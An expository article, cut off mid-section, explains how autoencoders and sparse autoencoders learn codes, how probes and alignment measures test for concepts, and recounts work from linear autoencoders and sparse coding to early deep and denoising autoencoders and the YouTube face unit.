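# Deep autoencoders, interpretable concepts and the recovery of features

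## What an autoencoder is, and what it would mean for one to learn a concept

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input. It turns the input into a list of numbers, called the code, and must then rebuild the input from the code alone. The training doesn't specify what the numbers should represent. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked whether some of them still come to represent things a person would recognise, such as a face, the digit 7 or a type of web traffic. More recently, interpretability researchers have trained autoencoders on the internal activity of other networks, mostly language models, hoping to find out what those networks represent.

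A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to reduce a measure of error, called the loss.

In an autoencoder the layers fall into two parts. The encoder maps the input $x$ to the code $z$, and the decoder maps the code to a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The usual loss, which MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes, gives for continuous data, is the squared difference summed over all the numbers in the input:

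$$z = \mathrm{enc}(x), \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{dec}(z), \qquad L = \sum_j (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 .$$

Take images of four pixels, two above two, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a code of two numbers. Suppose training has arrived at an encoder that averages the top row into $z_1$ and the bottom row into $z_2$, and a decoder that fills each row with its average. The image $(0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2)$, top row first, has the code $(0.85, 0.15)$ and the reconstruction $(0.85, 0.85, 0.15, 0.15)$. Every pixel is off by 0.05, so the loss is $4 \times 0.0025 = 0.01$. The diagonal image $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ comes out much worse: its code is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the reconstruction is uniform grey, and the loss is 1. (With purely linear layers like these, training finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, a much older statistical method.)

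A network trained only on horizontal bands can fail on diagonals and still be working as intended. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain in *Autoencoders*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, that designers deliberately prevent perfect copying so that the network has to prioritise some aspects of its input over others. Designers hope that the aspects it keeps are worth looking at.

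### Narrow codes, wide codes and depth

With four code units instead of two, the network could copy each pixel into its own unit and reach zero loss without learning anything about the images. The classical remedy is a bottleneck, a code narrower than the input. MIT suggests that for handwritten digits, a narrow code might hold the digit's identity, its rotation and the thickness of the stroke, because a few such numbers account for most of the variation in the pixels.

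A code can also be wider than the input, as long as something else prevents the autoencoder from simply copying the input. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the code has many units, but training allows only a few to be active for any one input. The reason, according to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is that a collection of texts or images spans many concepts, while a single sentence or picture contains only a handful.

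Depth is a separate choice from width. The encoder in the four-pixel example has one layer, which limits what a code unit can detect. For example, no unit that computes a single weighted sum can be active on both diagonal images, $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and silent on both banded ones, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The two diagonals add up to $(1,1,1,1)$ and so do the two bands, so the unit's totals for the diagonals have the same sum as its totals for the bands. If both diagonal totals are positive, at least one band total must be positive too, and the unit will be active on that band.

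One extra layer solves the problem. One hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_4 - x_2 - x_3 - 1)$, another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - x_1 - x_4 - 1)$, and the code unit adds the two, so it outputs 1 for either diagonal and 0 for either band. A deep autoencoder is one with several nonlinear layers in its encoder, its decoder or both. Given enough hidden units, a deep encoder can approximate any mapping from input to code arbitrarily well.

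An autoencoder can learn a useless mapping. *Autoencoders* describes a thought experiment in which the code is a single number. A powerful encoder assigns the number $i$ to the $i$-th training example, and the decoder uses that number to look the example up. The reconstruction is perfect, but the number only identifies which example to retrieve. The textbook adds that this exact scenario does not occur in practice. Even so, it shows that good compression is not enough evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts.

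### Raw data and the activations of another network

In the formulas, $x$ can stand for different things. In the older line of work, it is raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph or the measurements in a record of internet traffic. If the code matches anything real, it matches whatever produced the data, such as the object in front of the camera, its pose and the light, or the program that sent the packets.

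In the newer line of work, $x$ is a vector of activations, the numbers that the units of another, already trained network output while it processes, say, one word of a sentence. Researchers commonly call the units of this studied network neurons and the units of the SAE's code latents. The code should now match the features of the studied network, meaning the properties that this network represents and uses. Peng and colleagues recount that early SAEs on images had latents for edges, and that the first ones on a small one-layer language model had latents for "Arabic text" and for citations in scientific papers. Training a second network seemed worthwhile because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons.

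The two settings also allow different evidence. A researcher who suspects that a latent stands for something the language model uses can change that latent's contribution to the activations and see what happens to the model's output. Checking a code for photographs requires independent knowledge of what produced them, because photographs have no output to test.

### A unit, a direction or a cluster

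A concept here is a category or property that people can name and apply. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher of science Freiesleben (2023) describes what having a concept involves rather than defining concepts. Someone who has a concept can decide fairly competently whether it applies and can do the tasks that depend on it. On Freiesleben's account, part of a model represents a concept if that part is active when instances of the concept appear and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

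The "part" can be a single unit. In the four-pixel network, $z_1$ is the brightness of the top row, so a reader only has to look at one number to find it.

It can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. Suppose a second four-pixel network's code holds the sum and the difference of the two row averages, so that the first image above has the code $(1.00, 0.70)$. The decoder can recover 0.85 and 0.15 from these, and it reconstructs every possible image exactly as the first network does. The brightness of the top row is now half of one unit plus half of the other, rather than a single unit. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts this way in general. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many examples from language models, including sentiment, gender and the latitude of places. It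 also lists exceptions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, so no single direction captures them. These exceptions show that not *all* features are directions. The survey describes the weaker claim, that some features are directions, as very hard to refute.

A concept can also be a cluster, a region where the codes of similar inputs gather. MIT shows handwritten digits compressed to two numbers each, with images of the same digit lying close together although the network never saw a label. A code of two units cannot give each of the ten digits its own unit. The digits need not have their own directions either, since a cluster surrounded by others is not extreme along any line. The groups are real, but a person has to look at the images in one to learn that it is "the sevens".

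### What a probe can and cannot show

The linear probe is the standard tool for finding a concept along a direction. A researcher freezes the network, collects codes or activations for inputs that people have labelled, and trains a simple classifier that computes $w \cdot z + b$ and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive. Alain and Bengio introduced linear classifier probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and used them to compare the layers of a network.

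A probe for "the top row is brighter than 0.5" can use the weights $(1, 0)$ and the bias $-0.5$ on the first four-pixel network, and the weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the same bias on the second. Both probes compute 0.35 for the example image, and they agree on every other image too. Only the first network has a unit for the concept, but the probes are equally accurate, so their accuracy doesn't show whether a network has such a unit. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves the general result for rotated codes and points out that it doesn't hold for probes limited to a few coordinates. A researcher who wants to know about units should restrict the probe to one or a few of them.

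Another question is whether the model uses the information it encodes. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a probe shows that information is decodable, but they require a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to causally affect it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that removed information such as parts of speech from a model's activations and measured the damage to the model's main task. High probing accuracy did not always go with a large effect.

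A probe can also learn the task by itself. To check for this, researchers usually train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, which is called a control task. The difference between real and control accuracy is the probe's selectivity. A probe that got 95% on real labels and 90% on arbitrary ones would be weak evidence about the network. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes what researchers have taken good accuracy to mean, and finds that the conclusions it supports are much less obvious.

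Low accuracy is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. A stone's colour follows from its owner and whose turn it is, so the network did encode the information, but not in a form that a linear probe for colour could read.

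The probe has a further drawback as a test of whether concepts arise without labels, because the probe itself is trained with labels. The researcher chooses the concept, and training the probe picks out the direction. This procedure does not establish whether the concept has any special place in the autoencoder's representation.

### Detection, separation, approximation

If a probe is too generous a test, a stricter one must measure how well a unit fits a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies and a unit as the set of inputs on which it is active. Learning a concept means making the two sets align, and the paper distinguishes three degrees of alignment.

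- *Detection*: the unit is active on the whole concept. It may be active on other things too.
- *Separation*: the unit is active on the whole concept and on nothing else in the data.
- *Approximation*: the unit's active region matches the concept across the entire input space, including places where there are no data, up to a permitted error $\varepsilon$.

They also allow several units to do the job jointly, counting an input as included only when all of them are active.

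An example on the number line shows how far apart these are. Every input is a single number. Half the data belong to the concept and are spread evenly between 0 and 1; the other half are spread evenly between 3 and 4. We measure approximation by drawing test points evenly from $-5$ to 5 and counting the share on which unit and concept disagree. Zhang and colleagues measure the match on the data with the F1 score, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two sets, so 1 is a perfect match.

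| Active when | Concept covered | Other data included | F1 | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x < 4.5$ | all | all | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| $x < 2$ | all | none | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| $-0.1 < x < 1.1$ (two units jointly) | all | none | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| never | none | none | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The unit in the top row detects the concept but fails at everything else. Moving its threshold to 2 separates the available data perfectly, but the unit would also be active at $-4$, which is nothing like the concept. Similarly, a unit for "face" could sort every picture in a collection correctly and still fire on many kinds of pictures that the collection lacks.

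In the bottom row, a unit that is never active has a smaller approximation error than either single threshold, because the concept takes up only a tenth of the test range. The word "stronger" can therefore mislead. Zhang and colleagues note that a good approximation need not imply detection or separation unless the test points also give weight to the data. If half the test points come from the data, the inactive unit's error rises to 0.30 and the pair's falls to 0.01.

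If there were also other data between $-4$ and $-3$, no single threshold could isolate the concept. Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU latent can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can put the whole concept on one side and everything else on the other. In their experiments on image embeddings, the best single ReLU latent for the fish "tench" had an F1 of 0.446, while five latents jointly had 0.768. But when they compared ReLU with Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest activations, 12 of 15 concepts had their best overall score with a single Top-K latent. Whether a single unit can represent a concept well therefore depends partly on the choice of autoencoder.

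### Readable, and right

A code is readable, or interpretable, when short descriptions of its units predict when they are active. A description can be close but wrong. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 SAEs of the language model Gemma-2-2B for latents that stand for a word's first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the words starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents matched the letter. The one for "b" was also active on `getBean` and `listBox`, and something like "the letter near the start" would have described it better.

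Even if we can describe each unit perfectly, the units may not match the separate causes of the data. Suppose two lamps, one above and one below, light the four-pixel scene and vary independently. The first network's code gives the brightness of each lamp, while the second's gives the overall brightness and the contrast between top and bottom. Both codes are easy to describe, and both networks reconstruct the scene equally well, but only the first has one unit per lamp.

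Feature recovery means finding the causes that produced the data, or the features that a studied network uses. Researchers don't ask for the original order or units of measurement because, as *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) explains, the order is arbitrary and any change of scale in a feature can be undone by the opposite change in its coefficient. In a three-factor example from *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), the first code unit is twice the third factor, the second is minus the first factor, and the third is half the second factor. Factors of 4, 6 and 10 would have the code $(20, -4, 3)$, which counts as full recovery. A code made of the pairwise sums, $(10, 16, 14)$, contains the same information but does not count, because every unit mixes two factors.

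The problem of choosing between such codes is identifiable if the data allow only one solution, up to those harmless changes. The lamps are not identifiable from reconstruction error, because two different codes achieve the same error. Further assumptions can help. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two separately trained SAEs must nearly agree, up to order and sign, if, among other conditions, both reconstruct well and the combinations of active latents are varied enough. Such agreement makes an answer unique, but the answer is true only if the data arose in the way the autoencoder assumes.

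A correct code may also be unreadable. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses but people have no word for, and a code that recovered them correctly might look like noise to a reader. Whether an autoencoder's code is readable is therefore a separate question from whether it is correct. Good descriptions can show that a code is readable. Showing that it is correct takes knowledge of what produced the data, a proof that only one code fits under assumptions that hold, or, where the data are another network's activations, experiments on that network.

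## Linear autoencoders, sparse coding and the first deep autoencoders, 1989 to 2006

The first exact results about what autoencoders learn concern the simplest kind, which has one linear layer for encoding and one for decoding. Training such a network gives most of what principal component analysis (PCA) does. PCA starts from data points centred on zero. The first principal direction is the one along which the points vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The first $p$ directions span the $p$-dimensional subspace closest to the data, measured by squared distance.

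### The subspace without the axes

Let the encoder multiply an input $x$ by a matrix $B$ to get a code of $p$ numbers, and let the decoder multiply the code by a matrix $A$. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied the loss

$$E(A,B) = \sum_t \lVert x_t - A B x_t \rVert^2 .$$

They proved that every local minimum of the loss gives the same product $AB$, which projects each point perpendicularly onto the subspace spanned by the first $p$ principal directions. The proof assumes that the data have a different variance along each principal direction. Suppose these variances are 5, 3 and 1, and the code has two numbers. The best network keeps the first two directions and has an average loss of 1, the variance it discards. Networks that keep the first and third directions, or the second and third, have losses of 3 and 5. These are saddle points, where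 the slope is zero but some small change still lowers the loss, so training has no poor local minimum to get trapped in.

Extra layers help an autoencoder only if some of its layers are nonlinear, because a product of matrices is another matrix. Baldi showed in *Linear Learning* (1988) that a deep linear network with a bottleneck of $p$ units has the same optimum as the shallow one.

The theorem determines $AB$, but it doesn't determine $A$ and $B$ separately. For any invertible $p \times p$ matrix $C$,

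$$AB = (AC)(C^{-1}B).$$

An encoder with weights $C^{-1}B$ produces different codes, a decoder with weights $AC$ undoes the difference, and every reconstruction stays the same.

Take a code of two numbers. The decoder multiplies the first by a direction $d_1$ and the second by a direction $d_2$, both of length 1 and at right angles, so the code $(3, 0)$ decodes to $3d_1$. Now rotate all codes by 45 degrees, which turns $(3, 0)$ into about $(2.12, 2.12)$, and give the decoder the directions $(d_1 - d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The new reconstruction is

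$$2.12 \cdot \frac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt{2}} + 2.12 \cdot \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 3 d_1 .$$

The first code puts all the information about this input in one unit, and the second splits it equally between the two units, but both codes have the same loss.

Baldi and Hornik expected training from random weights to end with a $C$ that looks rather "random". They gave this as the main reason why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA and why the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units.

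Cottrell and Metcalfe, in *EMPATH* (1990), trained an autoencoder to compress 64-by-64-pixel photographs of faces into 40 hidden units, using 160 photographs of 20 people. The units were nonlinear, but earlier analysis had found that the hidden units of similar networks roughly spanned the principal subspace. The researchers could not interpret individual units, because what each one responded to looked like white noise. Yet a second network that received only the 40 activations identified the person in 99% of the training photographs and the person's sex in all of them. When the researchers ran PCA on the hidden activations and turned the resulting directions back into images, they saw ghostly whole faces.

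The same algebra applies to current tools. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* followed the small language model Pythia-160M through five generations of training on its own output. Fine-tuning an SAE on each generation largely restored its reconstructions. Probes that used the whole code also recovered, but probes limited to a few latents still performed worse than in a matched model trained on real text. A change of basis would produce this pattern, though the experiment does not establish that one occurred. The effect was less consistent in the larger Gemma-2-2B.

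### Penalties that choose a basis

Something other than reconstruction error has to determine the axes. A common penalty is the sum of the squares of all the weights. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that this penalty rules out stretching and shearing the code but still allows rotations and reflections. Rotation does not change a sum of squares. In the example above, $3^2 + 0^2$ and $2.12^2 + 2.12^2$ are both about 9. The principal directions can then be computed from the trained decoder, but its individual units need not correspond to them. The project began when the team was surprised by another researcher's theorem, which had seemed to show that plain linear autoencoders give the principal directions. They read the code and found that it included the weight penalty, and the researcher later retracted the theorem.

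Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, penalised each code unit's weights by a different amount. At the lowest loss, the least penalised unit encodes the direction with the most variance, the next least penalised unit encodes the next direction, and so on, with only the signs left open. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but turns towards the right axes very slowly, especially when the code is wide, and it is hard to tell from the training loss whether it has reached them. *PCAE* (2026) adds that these schemes don't carry over to nonlinear autoencoders.

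Even a network that finds the principal directions may not have found the causes of the data. In the four-pixel scene, if the two lamps light different pixels and one varies more than the other, the principal directions are those of the two lamps. If they vary equally, the variance is the same in every direction of their plane, so PCA cannot single out the lamps' directions. If both lamps light some of the same pixels, their directions are not at right angles, so PCA cannot return both.

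A sparsity penalty works differently. Instead of squares, it can add up the absolute values of the code. For $(3, 0)$ the sum is 3, and for the rotated code it is 4.24, so training with this penalty favours the first code over the second. (The decoder's directions must have a fixed length, or the network could shrink the code and enlarge the decoder to make up for it.)

However, the result that matters is the average over all the data, which depends on how the causes behave. Suppose two independent causes act along $d_1$ and $d_2$. The table compares a code with one unit per cause to the same code rotated by 45 degrees.

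| How each cause varies | Average penalty, one unit per cause | Average penalty, rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Usually 0, but 3 or −3 one time in ten | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Normal distribution with variance 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Spread evenly between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the penalty favors the code that matches the causes. In the second, it favors neither code, because a round normal cloud looks the same from every direction. In the third, it favors the wrong code. A sparsity penalty therefore builds in the assumption that causes are mostly absent and occasionally strong, and it helps recover them only where that assumption holds. Even then, the sparse code may not be the only one that fits, an issue that became important once researchers trained SAEs on language models.

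### Sparse coding on photographs

The assumption is plausible for small patches of photographs, which contain few edges each. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), tested how far it would go. They described an image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of small patterns $\phi_i$, called basis functions, with coefficients $a_i$, and minimised

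$$E = \sum_{x,y} \Big[ I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i \phi_i(x,y) \Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in the coefficients, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. For $S$ they tried the absolute value, $\log(1 + x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$, with similar results. The basis functions are now called a dictionary, and the coefficients are called the code. Peng and colleagues give the absolute-value version as one standard loss for an SAE.

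Unlike an autoencoder, the method has no encoder network to compute the code. For each patch, the algorithm holds the basis functions fixed and searches for the coefficients that minimize $E$. After every 100 patches, it adjusts the basis functions slightly to lower the average error and rescales them so that all coefficients keep the same variance. An SAE replaces the search with a trained encoder layer, which is much faster but may not find the best coefficients.

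Before turning to photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known features. One set used scattered bright pixels, another a few overlaid gratings, and a third a few overlapping striped patches that were not orthogonal. Each time, the algorithm started from random basis functions and learned the features used to build the images, which is feature recovery in the strict sense. PCA could not have recovered the features in the third set, because its components must be orthogonal.

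The photographs were ten natural scenes from the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. The researchers filtered them to even out the coarse and fine detail, cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and trained 192 basis functions on about 400,000 presentations. Most of the functions became short striped patterns, each at one place in the patch, one angle and one scale. They were roughly detectors for edges and bars. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The coefficients also became sparser. Their kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 to 20.

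PCA on patches of 8 by 8 pixels instead gave patterns that extended over the whole patch. A few of the first patterns looked oriented, but their orientation did not come from oriented structures in the scenes. PCA gave the same patterns for artificial noise that had the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural images but none of their edges.

Because the true ingredients of a photograph are unknown, unlike those of the artificial images, Olshausen and Field compared the basis functions with measurements of simple cells, neurons in the mammalian primary visual cortex that respond to edges at particular places and angles. The functions responded to a range of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide on average, against about 1.5 for the cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2. The researchers called this reasonably similar. The similarity is good evidence that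 sparseness and faithful reconstruction are enough to produce filters like those in the cortex. It does not show that edges are the causes of natural images, since an edge can itself be caused by a tree trunk, and no basis function represents a tree trunk. The researchers also listed what remained unexplained, including cells that respond to movement in one direction and the strongly nonlinear neurons at later stages of vision.

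Their algorithm still combines its patterns linearly, but it could find structure that PCA misses. PCA uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, while the sparsity term also depends on how often large values occur. The following year, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Interpretability researchers later adopted this arrangement.

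Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) made the limitation of PCA precise in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*. Their artificial data contain two hidden directions. The amounts of each, $\lambda$ and $\nu$, are dependent but uncorrelated, as when $\lambda$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and $\nu = \lambda^2 - 1$. They adjust the variance along the second direction so that it doesn't stand out, which makes the direction undetectable from correlations. A linear autoencoder therefore finds only the first direction, but an autoencoder with a single nonlinear unit can find both if its activation function suits the dependence between $\lambda$ and $\nu$.

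The nonlinear autoencoder nevertheless has the *higher* reconstruction error, because PCA is already optimal for one unit and squared error. A researcher who chose between the two networks by their loss on new data would choose the one that missed the second direction. (The single unit overlaps with both directions rather than separating them, so this is a weaker kind of recovery than one unit per cause.)

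### Deep autoencoders before 2006

An autoencoder whose decoder is a single linear layer cannot beat PCA on reconstruction, even if its encoder is nonlinear. Its reconstructions lie in a flat subspace, and PCA already finds the best-fitting flat subspace of that dimension. The decoder needs its own nonlinear hidden layer to produce a curved surface.

DeMers and Cottrell, in *Non-Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (1992), built such networks. One of their test cases was a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. PCA needs three numbers to describe a point on it, since the curve extends in all three dimensions, but the point's distance along the curve is enough to locate it. Their network consistently learned to encode each point as one number and decode it. They then took 160 face photographs, reduced each to its first 50 principal components, and compressed these into five numbers. A classifier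 given only the five numbers identified 95% of the people in 40 photographs it had not trained on.

The five numbers were clearly informative, and moving between the codes of two faces produced images that still looked like faces. But the researchers wrote that they were "unable to determine whether the dimensions are meaningful". They also warned of a version of the lookup-table problem, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode any dataset.

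Results on real data were mixed. *Fast Non-Linear Dimension Reduction* (1993) compared PCA, a deep autoencoder and a method that fits separate linear pieces to different regions of the data. Both nonlinear methods beat PCA on speech and images, but the piecewise method beat the autoencoder.

### Training one layer at a time

The main obstacle to deeper networks was training. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, explain that large starting weights lead to poor solutions, while small ones leave the early layers with almost no gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. Most of their units used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4. As the gradient passes back to the first layer, it is multiplied by that slope at every logistic layer, so six such layers shrink it at least 4,096-fold unless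 the weights compensate.

Their remedy was to find good starting weights first, one layer at a time. Each step trains a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one layer of visible units (the pixels, to begin with), one layer of hidden units, and connections that work in both directions. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Show the machine an image and switch each hidden unit on with a probability given by its weighted input.
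2. Use the hidden units to generate an image of the machine's own.
3. Compute the hidden units again from the generated image.
4. Strengthen each connection according to how often its two units were on together for the real image, and weaken it according to how often they were on together for the generated one.

The activities of the hidden units then serve as the data for the next machine. After training a stack of four or more machines this way, Hinton and Salakhutdinov unfolded it into an autoencoder. The encoder applied the stack's weights upwards, and the decoder applied the same weights downwards. They then trained the entire network to reduce its reconstruction error.

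Their first test used artificial images of curves, each drawn through three random points and therefore determined by six numbers. The pretrained deep network reconstructed new curves almost perfectly from six numbers, but without pretraining it produced the average training image for every input, even after prolonged training. The encoder for handwritten digits reduced 784 pixels to 30 numbers through layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units, and the encoder for patches of faces reduced 625 pixels to 30 numbers through layers of 2,000, 1,000 and 500 units.

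| Images | Numbers in the code | Squared error per image, autoencoder | Squared error per image, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 6 (PCA: 18) | 1.44 | 5.90 |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 3.00 | 13.87 |
| Face patches | 30 | 126 | 135 |

On the digits, a variant of PCA suited to pixels between 0 and 1 had an error of 8.01, which was better than standard PCA but still much worse than the autoencoder. On the faces, the autoencoder's error was only about 7% lower than PCA's. Hinton and Salakhutdinov argue that squared pixel error undervalues the fine detail that people notice in faces. This is reasonable, but it means the size of the improvement has to be judged by eye.

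It is less clear how much of this was due to depth. Among pretrained networks of about the same size, the deep one reconstructed the curves only slightly better than one with a single hidden layer on each side of the code, and the advantage disappeared as the networks grew. The deep networks could not learn without pretraining, while the shallow ones only learned more slowly without it.

The curves would have been an ideal test of feature recovery, because the six coordinates that generated each curve were known. However, the published comparison covers only reconstructions. It shows that six code units held the information in the six coordinates, but not that any unit matched any coordinate.

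### What the maps of digits and news stories show

The best-known results of the 2006 work are its two-dimensional plots. Hinton and Salakhutdinov trained a digit autoencoder with a code of two numbers, so that each image could be plotted as a point on a plane, and plotted 500 examples of each digit in a different colour. Most digits occupy their own regions in the autoencoder's plot, while the colours largely overlap in the corresponding PCA plot.

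They also trained an autoencoder on half of a collection of 804,414 newswire stories, which people had sorted into 103 topics. They represented each story by how often it used each of the 2,000 most common word stems. With a code of two numbers, stories on related topics again clustered together, more clearly than with latent semantic analysis, a standard document-search method based on PCA. With a code of ten numbers, the stories most similar to a given story shared its topic more often than those found by latent semantic analysis.

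The autoencoder was trained without labels, which were used only to colour the points on the maps. In that respect the coloured maps are better evidence than a probe, which is trained with labels. If the sevens lie together, learning to compress the pixels was enough to group them.

But the colours decide which grouping a viewer sees. Someone could colour the same points by the slant of the handwriting or the thickness of the stroke and might find an equally orderly map. To judge whether the digits separate without the help of colour, one would have to look for ten groups in the uncoloured points. The paper's supplement comes closer to this by showing small pictures of the digits instead of coloured dots. A viewer can then check that neighbours look alike, but still has to know that a 7 with a crossbar and a 7 without one belong together. A viewer can't check the news stories this way, because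 finding out a story's topic requires reading it.

In a separate experiment, Hinton and Salakhutdinov tested whether learning without labels helps a network classify digits. They pretrained a stack of layers on unlabelled digits, added ten output units, and trained the whole network with labels. It misclassified 1.2% of test images, against 1.6% for the best comparable network that started from random weights. Pretraining had evidently learned something useful for telling digits apart, but not the ten classes themselves, since the labelled stage still had to do much more than name them.

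The two axes of the maps have no particular meaning either. The code units in the digit and news autoencoders were linear, so the 1989 argument still applies at the narrowest point of the network, and a rotated or stretched map can give identical reconstructions. The sevens would still lie together on the new map, but each code unit would measure something else. Nonlinear layers permit many more changes that preserve the reconstructions, as later work on variational autoencoders proved in general.

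## Single units that respond to faces and cats, 2008 to 2013

The 2006 maps placed similar digits together, but neither axis of a map stood for anything in particular. In the following years, researchers trained autoencoders with much wider codes and examined the units one at a time. A few units responded to things that have names, such as faces and cats. Because a wide code makes it easy for an autoencoder to copy its input, these autoencoders needed a constraint other than a narrow code.

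### Learning by repairing damaged images

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, put the obstacle in the input. For each training image $x$, their procedure picks a fixed share of the pixels at random and sets them to 0. The encoder receives only the damaged image $\tilde{x}$, but the loss compares the reconstruction with the clean original:

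$$z = \mathrm{enc}(\tilde{x}), \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{dec}(z), \qquad \text{loss} = L(x, \hat{x}).$$

Suppose the two pixels in each row of a four-pixel image always match, as in $(0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1)$, and the damage blanks the first pixel. A network that copies its input returns $(0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1)$, with a squared error of 0.81, while one that fills each row with the larger of its two values has no error. That rule works only because the pixels in a row match, so a network that has learned it has learned how pixels in these images are related. If the four pixels varied independently, the other three would carry no information about the blank one, and the network could do no better than guess a typical brightness.

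Vincent and colleagues also give a geometric explanation. Real images lie near a curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and damage usually moves an image off that surface. To repair the image, the network has to learn where the surface is and how to move nearby points back to it.

Researchers had used autoencoders to remove noise since 1987. Vincent and colleagues used them instead to find good starting weights for a classifier. They trained three layers in turn, each to reconstruct the output of the layer below from a corrupted copy, and then trained the whole network with labels. On handwritten digits over photographic backgrounds, the error was 16.7%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary autoencoders. When the digits were also rotated, it was 44.5%, compared with 51.9%. The error was unchanged for rotated digits on a plain background and slightly higher for telling convex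 shapes from non-convex ones, at 19.1% compared with 18.4%. On most tasks, the best network had more units in its first layer than the image had pixels, typically 2,000 units for 784 pixels.

Damaging the input also changed the weights of the first layer. Without damage, many units had almost uniform grey patterns of weights, much like those of an untrained network. With 25% or 50% of the pixels blanked, more units had patterns resembling blobs and pen strokes, and with 50% blanked a few resembled whole characters. In the researchers' experience, penalising large weights did not have this effect. Vincent and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and did not measure how well any single unit picked out a digit, so the character-like patterns do not establish that any unit represented a concept.

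### A face unit from unlabelled video

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could develop a face detector from unlabelled images. An earlier network had done this, but its training images were all aligned pictures of faces, so people had already done part of the work by choosing them.

Le and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and scaled it to 200 by 200 pixels. To estimate how common faces were, they ran a standard face detector on 100,000 small patches of these frames. It found faces in fewer than 3% of the patches.

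Their network was a sparse autoencoder built from three identical stages. Each stage has three layers, which makes nine in all:

1. A filtering layer computes weighted sums. Each unit receives input from only a small region, its receptive field, which measures 18 by 18 pixels in the first stage. Units at different places have their own weights, whereas a convolutional network uses the same weights everywhere.
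2. A pooling layer combines neighbouring filters by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Filter outputs of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ both give 3, so a pooling unit's output can stay the same when a pattern moves from one filter to the next.
3. A normalisation layer subtracts the local average from each value and divides the result by the local strength of activity, which evens out differences in contrast.

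Training adjusts only the filtering layers. If $u = W_1^\top x$ are the filter outputs, the loss for one stage and one input is, apart from a constant weight inside the root,

$$\lVert W_2 u - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\epsilon + \sum_{i \in \text{pool } j} u_i^2}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The second term is a sparsity penalty on pools instead of single filters. Two filters with an output of 1 each add about 1.41 to the penalty if they share a pool and 2 if they don't. Training therefore tends to put filters that are active together into the same pool.

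In the second and third stages, $x$ is the output of the stage below. The encoder is deep, but each stage has a single linear decoding layer that reconstructs only that stage's input, so no decoder maps the top of the network back to the pixels.

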